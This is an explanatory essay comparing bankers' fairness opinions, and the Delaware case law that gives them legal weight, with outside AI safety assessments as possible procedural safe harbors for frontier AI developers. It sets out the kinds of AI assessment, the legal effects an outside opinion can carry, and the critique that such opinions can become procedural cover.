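# Fairness Opinions and Outside AI Safety Assessments as Procedural Safe Harbors

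## What are fairness opinions, outside AI assessments and procedural safe harbors?

A fairness opinion is a letter in which a bank or valuation firm tells a company's board that the price in a deal is fair from a financial point of view. An outside AI assessment is an examination of a model, or of its developer's safety practices, by a body other than the developer. In both cases, a decision-maker brings in an outsider before a risky step, and the outsider's opinion may later help show a court that the decision-maker took care. A procedural safe harbor is a rule or court practice that protects people because they took a specified step, even if their decision turns out badly.

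Fairness opinions predate outside AI assessments by decades. In its brochure for boards, *Fairness Opinion Advisory Service Sheet* (2025), the valuation firm Marshall Stevens acknowledges that no law requires fairness opinions and recommends them partly to reduce litigation risk. Davidoff (2006), in *Fairness Opinions*, cites research by Darren Kisgen and colleagues on mergers announced between 1994 and 2003, in which about 80 percent of the companies being sold had obtained one.

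### A fairness letter from the sale of Twitter

On April 25, 2022, Twitter agreed to sell itself to a company owned by Elon Musk for $54.20 a share in cash, about $44 billion in all. Twitter's board had asked Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan for their opinions on that price, and both banks delivered them the same day. Twitter's *Proxy Statement* (2022), sent to shareholders in July ahead of a September vote, includes both opinion letters in full.

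Goldman's letter is three pages long, and most of it covers what the bank assumed and what it declined to address. Goldman accepted Twitter's information as accurate without verifying it, and assumed that the forecasts reflected management's best estimates. It did not appraise Twitter's assets or look for other buyers. It gave no view on whether Twitter should sell, how the sale compared with the alternatives, or what the executives would receive, and it accepted no responsibility for updating the opinion if circumstances changed. It also made no recommendation on how any shareholder should vote. Goldman gave the opinion itself in one sentence at the end, concluding that $54.20 in cash was fair, from a financial point of view, to the shareholders other than Musk and his affiliates.

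Davidoff attributes this standard form to the banks' fear of liability, which he says even determines the addressee. A bank writes to the board rather than to the shareholders whose price it is judging, so that shareholders will find it harder to claim they relied on the letter. If a bank disclaims shareholder reliance outright, staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, in *Excerpt from Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline* (2000) calls for the company to disclose, among other things, that the disclaimer does not change the board's own duties.

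In a fairness opinion, the bank says that the price falls within a range it regards as fair. The opinion is not an appraisal and does not put a single value on the company. Davidoff found no agreed definition of fairness among practitioners, academics or standard-setters. A fair price also need not be the best one available, as Marshall Stevens tells its customers in its *Fairness Opinions Service Sheet*.

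The substance of a fairness opinion is in the analyses that the bankers present to the directors, usually in a document called a board book. J.P. Morgan valued a Twitter share in three ways.

J.P. Morgan first compared Twitter with four public companies: Alphabet, Meta, Pinterest and Snap. It divided the value of each business by its expected 2023 earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation, amortization and stock-based pay). The ratios ranged from 6.7 for Meta to 30.2 for Snap, with a median of 10.8. The bank used its professional judgment to choose a range of 15.0 to 17.5 for Twitter and applied it to management's forecast, which gave $49.70 to $57.50 a share. A linear extrapolation to the median ratio would give roughly $37. Choosing higher ratios made the offer look less generous, so it did not favor a finding of fairness, but it does show how much the result depends on the banker's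 judgment.

The bank then looked at what buyers had paid for similar companies since 2009, relative to the previous twelve months' earnings. It selected ratios from 28 to 36, which implied a value of $50.00 to $63.40 a share.

The last method was a discounted cash flow analysis, which adds up the cash a company should generate in future and marks it down because later money is worth less than money now. J.P. Morgan used management's projections through 2027 and then assumed that cash flow would grow at a constant rate. On the standard formula, the value of everything after the final forecast year is

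C × (1 + g) / (r − g),

where C is the last year's cash flow, g the growth rate and r the discount rate. J.P. Morgan set g between 6 and 7 percent and r between 10.25 and 11.25 percent. The gap between them therefore runs from 3.25 to 5.25 points, and that alone can move the result by about 60 percent. The bank's range was $36.50 to $57.60.

The agreed price sits inside all three ranges. So would any price from $50.00 to $57.50.

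Goldman's fee was about $80 million, of which $15 million became payable when Twitter announced the deal and the rest only if the deal closed. J.P. Morgan stood to receive $53 million, including $5 million due when it delivered its opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman, JPMorgan Could Get $133 Million for Advising Twitter* (2022). A contingent fee is one that is paid, or grows, only if the deal closes or the result is favorable. Both banks disclosed their contingent fees in their letters.

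### Four kinds of outside AI assessment

AI has no equivalent standard letter. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, commonly adopt safety frameworks that list the capabilities they would consider dangerous and the protections they would then apply. Their own staff do most of the testing under these frameworks. Outsiders, including government institutes, nonprofits and private firms, examine different parts of the work, and the conclusions their findings can support depend on which part they examined.

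Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model can do things such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure shows only that this version did not manage the task with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it. A test may also measure the wrong skill. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns that questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon, and that hacking exercises may reward puzzle-solving. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results.

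A second group of testers attacks a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. These safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. A successful attack proves that the tested system has a vulnerability, while a failed campaign shows only that people of a certain skill did not find one in the time they had. These findings go out of date quickly because developers keep changing both models and filters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) caution in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion accurate at the time of an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

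Audits against a developer's own safety framework concern the company's conduct more than the model's abilities. The auditor examines records, systems and statements to establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised and applied the protections the results called for. A clean audit is evidence that the company followed its framework, but a company that faithfully follows a weak framework will also pass. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much more auditing, accept that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

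The last kind is a review of the developer's risk report, the document in which a company argues from its test results and safeguards that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls something close to this "holistic review", in which reviewers trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Reviewers can then judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is correct, unless they can also rerun the tests.

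The last of the four most resembles a fairness opinion, because the outsider is judging a conclusion based largely on the client's figures. But a reviewer who challenges the developer's assumptions goes further than J.P. Morgan, which expressly declined to challenge Twitter's forecasts.

### Why courts look at how a board decided

A fairness opinion has legal value because of directors' duty of care. Under the law of Delaware, where more than half of US public companies were incorporated when Davidoff wrote, this duty requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate properly before they act. The separate duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests, or those of someone they are beholden to, ahead of the company's.

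A shareholder who sues directors for breaching their duty of care must prove gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. Wachtell Lipton's *Takeover Law and Practice* (2026), a law firm's guide to mergers, defines this, in the Delaware courts' words, as "reckless indifference or actions that are without the bounds of reason." If directors have no conflict of interest and have informed themselves, the business judgment rule applies, and judges will not second-guess a decision that had some rational business purpose, even if the results are terrible.

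The courts' stated reason is that shareholders want directors to take worthwhile risks. A project with a 60 percent chance of tripling the company's money and a 40 percent chance of losing all of it returns an average of $1.80 for every dollar invested, so a company that can absorb the loss may sensibly take it on. If directors had to pay for each failure, they would turn such projects down. A bad outcome is also weak evidence that the decision was careless, so judges ask what the directors knew, how long they deliberated and whom they consulted.

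Under the reliance defense, Delaware law "fully protects" directors who rely in good faith on an expert the company chose with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe to be within that expert's competence. *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 decision against directors who had sold their company without a proper valuation, made fairness opinions from bankers close to routine. As Wachtell Lipton stresses, directors still cannot delegate the decision to an adviser.

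Delaware companies may also write into their charters that directors will not owe damages for breaches of the duty of care, and so many have done so that independent directors very rarely pay. A court can still order other remedies for a careless process, and an adviser who knowingly helped in the breach can be held liable.

None of this carries over automatically to an AI developer. The business judgment rule protects directors from claims over their management of the company. A stranger injured by an AI system would more likely sue the developer than its directors, often for ordinary negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards of care for deploying frontier AI as unsettled.

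### How much an outside opinion can count for

The legal effect of an outside opinion can range from none to decisive. The effects differ mainly in who has to prove what and whether a defendant can end the case early.

| Legal effect | What it does for the defendant | How the other side can overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars the claim once the defendant has taken the specified step | By showing that the defendant did not meet the conditions |
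| Affirmative defense | Defeats the claim if the defendant proves the conditions of the defense | By undermining that proof, for example by showing that the defendant chose the expert carelessly |
| Rebuttable presumption | Obliges the court to conclude that the defendant took care, unless someone disproves it | By proving a lack of care |
| Relevant evidence | Gives the judge or jury something to weigh | By offering better evidence, or reasons to discount the opinion |
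| No effect | Nothing | No need |

Delaware comes close to the top of this scale for certain deals in which a director or officer has a conflict of interest. Its statute, amended in 2025, shields such a deal from most challenges if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it knowing the material facts about the conflict. The protection depends on that vote, not on an outsider's letter. The reliance defense fits best in the second row. The third row is the effect that some proposed AI audit statutes would give to a private assessor's approval.

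Without such a statute, an AI assessment is at most relevant evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to provide such evidence by documenting care before any harm occurs. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay however careful it was, so proof of care would not defeat the claim.

### Procedural cover

The more protection an outside opinion brings, the stronger the reason to buy one, even if nobody wants the advice. An outside opinion is procedural cover if it was obtained for protection and would not have changed the decision, whatever it concluded. If a board wants protection but would still walk away from a deal if its bankers objected, their opinion is more than cover. An opinion obtained as cover can still be correct, since the price may be fair even if the board would have signed regardless.

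The second part is hard to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. Twitter's board received its two opinions on the day it signed the merger agreement. Bankers usually present their opinion at the meeting where the directors decide, so the timing does not show whether the board was waiting for the answer or had already made up its mind. The same is true when a developer receives an outside test report shortly before releasing a model. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know whether the assessor was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, whether it saw enough to reach one, and whether the decision could still have changed. Those facts determine whether outside AI assessments are becoming procedural cover, as critics say fairness opinions did, or real evidence that a developer took care.

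## How did a banker's letter come to protect directors, and where does the protection stop?

In September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, which earned most of its money by leasing railcars, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share. They had no fairness opinion and no valuation of the company. Shareholders sued, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held, three to two, that the directors had breached their duty of care. The decision is the main reason boards buy fairness opinions, even though the court said that the law does not require them.

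### How Trans Union's board sold the company

The price began as a financing calculation, and nobody had tried to work out what the company was worth. Trans Union's finance department had checked whether the company's cash flow could repay the debt from a leveraged buyout, a purchase made largely with borrowed money. On its figures, $50 a share looked very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, who was nearing mandatory retirement at 65, settled on $55 and asked the controller to test it. He took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover investor he knew socially, who agreed to it and demanded an answer within three days.

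Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors why. He did not invite Salomon Brothers, the company's investment bank. He spoke for twenty minutes but did not say that he had proposed the $55 price himself or how he had arrived at it. The merger agreement reached the directors too late for them to review it. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range. No director asked him why or asked to see his study. The board approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, without reading it, at a party he was hosting.

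In court, the directors pointed out that $55 was $17 above the market price. The majority replied that a premium over the market price proves little if the market has undervalued the company, as Trans Union's own directors believed it had. The directors also said that they had left the deal open to better offers. The majority found that they had no rational basis for expecting a real market test, since the agreement barred the company from seeking other buyers. It also found that the directors' long business experience did not make up for the missing valuation.

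The majority concluded that the directors had been grossly negligent. The shareholders had not claimed that $55 was grossly inadequate, and the court did not find that it was. It sent the case back for a hearing on the shares' value on the day of the vote, and the directors would owe the difference if that value was above $55. Trans Union had about 12.5 million shares, so each extra dollar of value could have cost the directors up to $12.5 million. They settled for $23.5 million, which their insurers and Pritzker paid.

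Justice McNeilly, dissenting, thought the majority had ignored how much the directors already knew. The five outside directors had 78 years of combined experience as chief executives, and the board had recently reviewed a five-year forecast and a long study of the business by outside consultants. After the vote, Salomon Brothers listed more than 150 possible partners and found no firm offer above $55. That search is weak evidence that the price was right. General Electric's finance arm was prepared to offer $2 to $5 more a share but would not bid against the signed agreement. The buyout firm KKR offered $60 but withdrew within hours, after a Trans Union executive who had just spoken to Van Gorkom dropped out of its buying group.

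### Why boards bought letters anyway

The majority wrote that the law required neither an outside valuation nor a fairness opinion, and that a company's managers may be better placed than outsiders to value it. The board could have asked Romans for a fairness study in the 36 hours left before Pritzker's deadline. Several directors testified that the company's lawyer had told them they did not need a fairness opinion. The judges agreed that this advice, if he gave it, was correct, but considered it no defense for a board that had no other information about the company's value.

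A board reading the decision could see that a banker's letter would have answered most of these criticisms. None of Trans Union's directors was a banker or financial analyst, and nobody had given them a document supporting the price. A fairness opinion would have supplied the expertise and the document before the vote. The company pays for the opinion, but the directors would have had to pay damages for a careless decision themselves.

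The court's ruling on disclosure gave boards another reason to get a fairness opinion. The court held that shareholders should have been told before voting that the board lacked adequate information about the company's value. It also listed the board's failure to seek an independent fairness opinion among the facts the company had disclosed too late. A board that goes without a letter may therefore have to tell its shareholders so and explain what it relied on instead.

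Wee, in *Keeping Faith With Your Investment Banker*, credits the case with starting the spread of fairness opinions. Davidoff goes further, describing an "implicit fairness opinion requirement" that Delaware's courts periodically reassert. The legal scholar Daniel Fischel called the decision one of the worst in the history of corporate law, partly because it exposed independent directors to enormous damages for selling a company well above its market price.

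### What section 141(e) requires

The statute behind the reliance defense, section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, already existed in 1980, and Trans Union's directors invoked it. The court ruled that Van Gorkom's and Romans' statements at the meeting were not "reports" under the statute. Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had not read, and Romans' figures were not a valuation. The judges wrote that a report has to bear on the question before the board and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance."

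Today the statute covers information, opinions, reports and statements from the company's own officers or from an outside expert. The expert need not be a banker, so an AI company's board could in principle invoke the statute for advice from a model evaluator. For an outside expert, the defense has several elements.

The directors must actually have relied on the advice, and in good faith. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes good faith as the most important requirement and the trickiest. A director who knows that an opinion rests on false figures cannot rely on it in good faith, even if a prestigious bank signed it.

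The directors must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's professional competence. For a fairness opinion, the price meets this requirement. But directors cannot rely on the opinion for subjects the bank expressly left out. Goldman's letter to Twitter's board, for example, left out whether the company should be sold at all.

The company, or someone acting on its behalf, must have selected the expert with reasonable care. The directors need not run the search themselves, but if a chief executive who wants the deal also picks the banker and the board asks no questions about the choice, the selection is harder to defend.

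A director's own expertise can narrow the protection. Emerging Communications, a telephone company, went private in 1998 at $10.25 a share, and a Delaware court later valued the shares at $38.05. The controlling shareholder had kept newer and better forecasts from the bank that wrote the fairness opinion. The court held in 2004 that one outside director, an investment banker, had no right to rely on the opinion, as the law firm Perkins Coie recounts in its advice to public companies. He had the training to see that the price was too low, though another director might have been excused for missing the problem.

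The defense also works best for directors with no personal stake. Some decisions of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, confine it to disinterested directors accused of carelessness. Thomas Uebler objects to these decisions in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, arguing that the statute protects directors in general and that those with a conflict should be able to use it too. Under the court's narrower reading, a banker's letter can still be evidence in a case about disloyalty, but it does not end the case.

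### How a plaintiff can defeat reliance

Courts presume that directors who consulted an expert relied on the expert properly. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a pay contract at Disney. In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood talent agent, as its president. His contract promised large payments if the company dismissed him without proving serious misconduct. He left after about 14 months with cash and stock options that the shareholders' complaint valued at more than $140 million.

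The board had taken advice from Graef Crystal, a specialist in executive pay. Crystal later said that nobody had added up what Ovitz's early departure would cost, and that he wished they had. The judges accepted that the cost was material and that someone could have calculated it from the information at hand. They nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the complaint, because an expert's later regret did not show that the directors had been wrong to rely on him at the time. Plaintiffs had to allege particular facts showing, for example, one of the following:

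- The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
- The company chose the expert without reasonable care, and the directors were responsible for that.
- The missing information was so obvious that it was grossly negligent to overlook it, whatever the expert did or did not advise.
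- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

A shareholder who could prove that a board obtained its letter as procedural cover would have a good argument under the first item, because directors who would have signed regardless did not really rely on the letter. But shareholders must plead the facts showing this before they can demand documents and testimony through the lawsuit. They can first inspect some company records under section 220 of the corporation law, though a 2025 amendment limited this mostly to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations. Those papers normally record that the directors received and discussed the opinion, and they are much less likely to include an email in which an executive calls the letter a formality.

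The court let the Disney shareholders rewrite their complaint, and the new version survived a motion to dismiss. A 37-day trial followed over the severance package, which the Delaware Supreme Court by then put at $130 million. The trial judge ruled for the defendants on every count, according to Potter Anderson's *Disney for Deal Lawyers* (2006). The directors won even though the Supreme Court, going by the earlier complaint, had called their process "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory" in 2000. Reliance on an expert can therefore protect directors whose conduct falls well short of good practice.

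The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger drew a similar lesson from a later dispute involving Selectica, a software company whose board used a takeover defense to preserve its tax losses. The firm described a "great depth of protection" for directors who take advice from qualified experts.

### What charter clauses leave for the letter to do

In 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature passed section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter protect directors from damages for carelessness. The State of Delaware says the provision is meant to encourage creative management and risks taken in good faith. If directors today sold a company with such a clause the way Trans Union's directors sold theirs, they would probably owe no damages.

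Such a clause cannot protect directors who acted disloyally or in bad faith. Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* suggests that this is one reason lawsuits came to focus on good faith, since damages were still available for bad faith. Since 2022, companies have also been able to protect certain senior officers, but only against claims that shareholders bring for their own losses. An officer can still owe damages for carelessness when the claim belongs to the company.

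Directors now rarely owe damages for carelessness, so a fairness opinion is worth less to them than it was in 1985. It can still help persuade a judge not to delay the deal over a careless process. The opinion also makes it harder to argue that the directors knowingly ignored their duties, which would be bad faith. And it can help protect the banker and buyer, because shareholders cannot accuse either of helping the directors breach their duties if there was no breach.

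Directors also care about their reputations, and it is less clear that reliance on a banker protects those. The statute says directors are "fully protected," which might mean that they did nothing wrong or only that they owe no damages. In a footnote to its 2014 ruling on the sale of the ambulance company Rural/Metro, the Court of Chancery took the narrower view, that a judge may find directors breached their duty even though section 141(e) shields them from liability. Skadden (2014) objected that a conscientious director who relied on a competent adviser should be protected from both liability and a finding of breach. The footnote did not settle the question, because section 141(e) was not at issue in the ruling.

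### Deals with a controlling shareholder

A fairness opinion protects directors much less when the people behind a deal are on both sides of it. In 2004 Grupo México controlled Southern Peru, a copper company listed in New York, and owned nearly all of Minera México, a private mining company. It proposed that Southern Peru buy its Minera stake for about $3.1 billion in new Southern Peru shares. Southern Peru set up a committee of independent directors, which hired Goldman Sachs.

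Goldman's early work valued Minera at more than $1 billion below the asking price. The committee continued with the deal and, with its bankers, switched to comparing the two companies' estimated values. They estimated that the shares Southern Peru would hand over were worth less than their market price, which made the exchange look even. Goldman then gave its opinion that the deal was fair to Southern Peru. More than five months passed before the shareholders voted. Southern Peru's results and share price improved in that time, but the committee never asked Goldman to update its analysis.

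The Court of Chancery reviewed the deal for entire fairness, a test in which judges examine the process and the price, and the defendants normally have to prove that both were fair. In its *Southern Peru* ruling (2011), the court found that the committee had looked for ways to justify the controlling shareholder's price instead of testing it. Southern Peru's shares were worth their market price because the company could have sold them for cash. The court ordered Grupo México's subsidiary and the directors tied to it to pay about $1.35 billion, or just over $2 billion with interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2012.

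The independent directors who had obtained the opinion paid nothing. The judge had dismissed them before trial under the company's charter clause because the shareholders had no evidence of disloyalty. The letter did not protect the people with the most at stake, because under entire fairness the court examined the price itself and found the bankers' reasoning unpersuasive.

Delaware's amendment of section 144, passed in March 2025 as Senate Bill 21, makes a similar outcome less likely. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says the bill was widely viewed as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state. Before the amendment, a controlling shareholder generally needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid the entire fairness test. Either approval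 is now enough for most deals. Going-private transactions, which Mayer Brown's *Summary Table* (2025) lists separately, still need both.

A deal like Southern Peru's would fall in the larger group, because the company was making a purchase and its shares stayed on the market. A committee's approval could therefore bring it within the safe harbor, but only if the committee had the power to negotiate and to say no. Southern Peru's committee could only evaluate the proposal, so the original approval might still fail. A committee must also know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. A fairness opinion is useful evidence that the committee was not grossly negligent, so the amendment probably makes the letter more valuable to controlling shareholders than it was in 2011. If a deal qualifies, the law also rules out court orders as well as damages, which is more protection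 than a charter clause gives.

Shareholders challenged the amendment in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on February 27, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the legislature had not unlawfully taken away the Court of Chancery's powers and could apply the new rules to claims over earlier deals. Some past transactions may therefore qualify too, as Mayer Brown (2025) had advised its clients. The new rules do not affect lawsuits that were already pending on February 17, 2025.

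### Conflicted bankers

Rural/Metro's directors had two fairness opinions when they sold the company in 2011 to Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm, for $17.25 a share, or about $438 million. One came from RBC Capital Markets, the main adviser on the sale, and the other from Moelis, a smaller investment bank. RBC stood to earn about $5 million for its advice. It also hoped to lend to the buyers of Rural/Metro and of a larger ambulance company for sale at the same time. Lending to both would have earned it roughly $60 million in fees.

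After a trial, the Court of Chancery found that RBC had timed the sale to help it win lending business. While its bankers were still asking Warburg Pincus for a role in the financing, they lowered their estimates of Rural/Metro's value to make the offer look better. The directors did not know about these last efforts to win the loan. They first received a valuation less than two hours before the late-night meeting at which they approved the sale.

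The court valued the shares at $21.42, $4.17 above the sale price, and ordered RBC to pay $75.8 million for aiding the directors' breach of duty. The directors and Moelis had settled before trial for $11.6 million in total. RBC argued that it should not have to pay for a breach when the charter clause would have excused the directors from paying. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the award and rejected that argument because Section 102(b)(7) protects directors but not their advisers.

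The judges in the case held that directors must watch for conflicts among their own advisers. Directors may accept a banker with a conflict, but they need to know about it and respond to it. The Supreme Court declined to endorse the trial judge's description of financial advisers as gatekeepers. A bank's duties to its client come mainly from their contract, and a bank that gives poor advice without knowingly misleading anyone is unlikely to be liable on this theory.

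The 2025 amendment protects directors, officers, controlling stockholders and members of control groups, according to Mayer Brown. It does not give bankers a safe harbor of their own. But claims for aiding a breach became harder to win that year. In the *Columbia Pipeline* case, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a judgment of about $400 million against a pipeline buyer. It required proof that the buyer actually knew both that the seller's executives were breaching their duties and that its own part in the breach was wrongful. The same requirement applies to bankers, although a bank that deceives its own client, as RBC did, would have trouble claiming ignorance.

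### The stricter test for pension money

US pension law gives less weight to an outside opinion. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the managers of a company pension plan must act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters. A plaintiff does not have to prove gross negligence. If the plan buys shares from a company insider or sells shares to one, the managers must prove that the price was adequate.

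In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), a federal appeals court considered an employee stock plan that had bought shares from the company's chairman and main owner. The plan's managers had relied on an appraisal that was more than a year old and prepared for another purpose, and the company had since fallen short of the forecasts used in it. The court wrote that an appraisal is "not a magic wand that fiduciaries may simply wave over a transaction." The managers had to make sure the expert's information was complete and up to date, though they did not have to become valuation experts. Two years later the Delaware Supreme Court cited the case in *Van Gorkom*, where it said that directors must assess information "with a critical eye."

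Another appeals court turned these ideas into a three-part test in *Howard v. Shay* (1996). Pension managers who want to rely on an expert must

1. investigate the expert's qualifications,
2. give the expert complete and accurate information, and
3. make certain that relying on the advice is reasonably justified in the circumstances.

In that case an employee plan had sold its shares to the company's chief executive, who was also one of the plan's managers. The managers had accepted an accounting firm's valuation of the shares without properly examining the assumptions behind it. The court held they had breached their duty. It treated an independent assessment as evidence of a thorough investigation, but not as a complete defense.

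Bankers do not usually check the client's figures. This is the main weakness of fairness opinions, and it is also what makes the test hardest to meet. In Delaware, directors can still rely on the opinion unless a plaintiff shows that they did so in bad faith or with gross negligence. Under ERISA, pension managers must make sure the figures are right before handing them over, then read the valuation closely enough to notice a doubtful assumption. ERISA also voids any plan provision that would relieve them of liability if they fail.

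## Are fairness opinions rubber stamps?

Fairness opinions are not quite rubber stamps, because the bank has to produce a valuation and some offers are too low for any respectable valuation to support. But the range of prices the bank can defend is wide, and the managers who choose the bank usually want the deal. Critics and defenders agree on most of this. They disagree about how much the incentives distort the valuations, which economists have been able to study because US companies disclose their bankers' fees and valuations to shareholders.

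### Why critics expect a favorable answer

*Fairness Opinions: How Fair Are They and What Can Be Done About It?*, by the law professors Bebchuk and Kahan (1989), is the fullest early version of the critique. They acknowledged that others had already called fairness opinions rubber stamps, and they set out to explain why a reputable bank would keep approving what its client wanted.

A bank's fee can give it a reason to find a deal fair. When two utilities, Cleveland Electric and Toledo Edison, proposed to merge in 1985, Morgan Stanley stood to earn $3.794 million if the merger closed and $350,000 if it did not. Finding the terms unfair would have put more than $3.4 million at risk. A fee can also give the bank a reason to oppose a deal. CTS, a company resisting a hostile bid from Dynamics, promised Smith Barney a $75,000 bonus if Dynamics lost its fight for shareholders' votes. Smith Barney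 also wrote the opinion on Dynamics' offer and found it unfair.

Bankers reply that a seller usually pays them a percentage of the price, so they gain by holding out for more. Bebchuk and Kahan tested this with some arithmetic. Suppose a bank earns 0.1 percent of the price and could push an offer from $100 million to $110 million. Success adds $10,000 to a fee of $100,000, but if the buyer walks away the bank loses the whole $100,000. If p is the chance that the buyer walks away, the bank gains by pushing only if

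(1 − p) × $110,000 > $100,000,

which means that p must be below about 9 percent. The percentage cancels out, so a bank on a richer fee faces the same limit. At a 5 percent risk, the push raises the bank's expected fee by just $4,500.

The bank also has a reason to support the deal if it wants future clients. Managers choose the banks, and they and their law firms would soon hear that a bank had blocked a deal by insisting on a better price. Bebchuk and Kahan thought this could be a much stronger incentive than the fee in any one transaction. It would remain even if banks charged flat fees, because a merger brings the bank further work only if it is completed.

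Critics doubt that concern for reputation does much to stop banks from favoring their clients. The investment bank Dillon Read told the directors of Stokely-Van Camp, a food company, that $55 a share was a fair price for a management buyout. Quaker Oats eventually paid $77. A federal appeals court later gave weight to a Dillon Read opinion in a different case, which Bebchuk and Kahan took as a sign that judges look at a bank's general standing rather than its record on fairness. Cleveland (2006), in *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions*, argued that outsiders know too little about the quality of these opinions to punish poor ones, so banks would favor their clients even for much smaller fees. He also thought that bankers' cognitive biases push them the same way, so they can favor a client without meaning to.

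Davidoff put more emphasis on valuation methods. He argued that banks often depart from best practice in finance when they value companies, and that their conflicts of interest make this worse. On his account, much of the analysis would still be unreliable without those conflicts.

### How one offer can look stingy or generous

A banker has to decide what "fair" means before calculating anything. Bebchuk and Kahan listed several defensible meanings for a company that has received an offer. A fair price might be the company's value if it stays independent, the price it would fetch at auction, or the price two unconnected parties would reach by bargaining. Banks generally did not disclose which meaning they had used.

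The standard also tended to change with the managers' wishes. Banks asked whether a reasonable board could accept the price in a friendly deal, but whether shareholders could get a better one in a hostile bid. So the same price could be fair when the managers wanted to sell and inadequate when they did not. *Fairness Opinions: How Fair Are They and Why We Should Do Nothing About It* (Carney 1992) gives the example of a banker who valued a company at $45 a share during a hostile bid and within a year declared $38.50 fair in a friendly acquisition.

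Even after the banker has settled on what "fair" means, the calculation leaves room for choice. If a company should produce $100 million in cash next year, and that amount should grow at a steady rate afterward, its value is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. A cautious banker might choose a discount rate of 11 percent and growth of 2 percent, which gives $100 million / 0.09, or about $1.11 billion. A more optimistic banker might choose 9 percent and 3 percent, which gives $100 million / 0.06, or about $1.67 billion. Neither pair of rates is outlandish, yet the second value is 50 percent higher.

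Suppose a buyer offers $1.2 billion. The bank can call the price fair because it lies inside the range, although it is only about a sixth of the way up from the bottom. A shareholder who reads only the letter's conclusion would not know that the price is so low in the range. If the bank used only the optimistic rates, the same offer would fall nearly $500 million short.

The range also depends on the cash flow forecast, which the company's own managers normally supply. The next table changes only the forecast and keeps both pairs of rates and the $1.2 billion offer the same.

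| Forecast of next year's cash flow | Low value (11% and 2%) | High value (9% and 3%) | Where the offer falls in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.11 billion | $1.67 billion | 16% of the way up |
| $90 million | $1.00 billion | $1.50 billion | 40% of the way up |
| $80 million | $0.89 billion | $1.33 billion | 70% of the way up |

If the managers cut their forecast by a fifth, an offer that was near the bottom of the valuation range looks generous. Bankers rarely check such forecasts, so a bank can do its own work honestly and still give the managers the answer they want.

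Actual disagreements can be wider than the one in this example. In a 1985 Delaware case over United States Sugar, expert valuations ranged from $52 to $122 a share. Bebchuk and Kahan accepted, however, that a bank would lose credibility if it kept calling plainly unreasonable prices fair. In the example, no combination of the two sets of rates and the $100 million forecast would support an offer of $1 billion. The letter therefore rules out some offers, but mostly ones that an attentive board would probably question anyway.

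Their main remedy was to make banks state how they define fairness and their full range of fair prices. If reasonable values run from $50 to $90 a share, a bank can easily defend saying only that $55 is fair. Publishing a range that made $55 look generous would be harder, because the bank would need to defend the assumptions behind both ends.

Carney agreed with much of the diagnosis. He said the letters served "primarily to protect decisions boards had already decided to make", and called them a costly tax that legal rules impose on business. But he did not think better rules could make them much more precise, because a company is worth what some buyer will pay and a banker cannot know every buyer's plans. In one sale he saw firsthand, the buyer's offer was too high to fit on any chart the seller's bankers might have prepared.

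His point weakens the critics' favorite kind of evidence. A later, higher bid, like Quaker's for Stokely, does not prove that the first bank was biased, because the second bidder may have had more to gain. The well-known cases also come largely from lawsuits and press coverage, which overrepresent deals that went wrong. Finding out whether bankers' incentives matter in ordinary deals requires a larger sample.

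### Do contingent fees lead to lower prices?

If contingent fees make banks too willing to approve a deal, sellers should get better prices when more of the bank's fee is fixed. Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005), in *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*, looked for this pattern in 170 friendly cash takeovers, each worth more than $100 million, announced between 1994 and 2002 and later completed. They measured the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeded the seller's share price four weeks before the announcement.

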